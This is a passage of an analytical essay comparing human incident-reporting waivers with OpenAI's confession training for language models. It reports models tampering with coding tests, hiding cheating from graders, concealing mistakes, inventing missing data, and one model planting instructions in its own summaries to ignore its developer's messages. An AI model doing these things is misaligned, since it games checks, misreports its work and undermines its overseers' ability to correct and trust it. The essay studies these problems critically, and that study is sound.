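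Protecting employees has much less effect on liability. If the engineer keeps the job after reporting an honest mistake, Hugging Face can still sue the developer, and a regulator can still fine it. Angelucci and Han's model also protects the employee while penalizing the company, though the company's penalty is reduced. The engineer's report may make a claim against the company easier to prove, which gives managers a reason to dislike promising this protection and legislators a reason to require it.

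### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make its models report on themselves. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, which it published in December 2025, addresses the problem that a model in training is rewarded for answers that look good to a grader, so it can score better by hiding that it cheated.

In confession training, the model first does its task and a grader scores the answer as usual. The model is then asked for a confession, a full account of whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. The confession gets a separate score that depends only on honesty and doesn't affect the task score. A model that passed a coding test by tampering with it therefore keeps the reward for passing and can earn a second reward by admitting the tampering.

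The method assumes that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the second reward. This seems most likely to be true for flagrant misbehaviour, where a false account would have to be consistent with everything else the model did.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehaviour, including some not used in training. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. This figure combines how often the model misbehaves with how often it hides it, so it does not show how reliably the model confesses. If the model misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, it confessed to 78 per cent of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in 5 per cent, it confessed to 12 per cent. OpenAI also found that the model's confessions were often honest before this training, which made them only modestly more so.

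Confession training resembles a sanction waiver. In the decision model, R falls to zero because an admission carries no penalty, and b rises because honesty is rewarded. But a waiver works by changing what a person expects. A pilot has to know about the promise, believe it, and decide to report. Training changes how an AI model tends to behave, whether or not the model can be said to expect anything. Evidence that frightened people keep quiet is therefore no reason to think confession training works, and its success would not be evidence about how to treat engineers.

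The waiver in confession training also covers deliberate violations. A model that cheats on purpose and admits it earns both rewards, and critics feared that pilots would exploit NASA's form in the same way. Confessions make cheating easier to find but don't stop it, so the developer still has to remove the cause, for instance by fixing the test that the model exploited. If the developer instead used confessions to penalise the cheating, it would link the two scores again and could teach the model to confess less.

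A confession is also an answer to a question, so it is more like an interview after an incident than a voluntary report. A model can confess only to what it has identified as wrong. If it explains away evidence that its target is real, as Anthropic concluded its own models had done, its confession might sound honest but leave out the break-in.

Cases OpenAI published in September 2026 show that models were still hiding things. Versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in training tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developer's messages into summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 instances. Fried and Sabin do not say whether either model had learned to confess. Developers can usually compare a confession with a complete record of the model's actions, which gives them an advantage over an airline that suspects a pilot of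 leaving something out.
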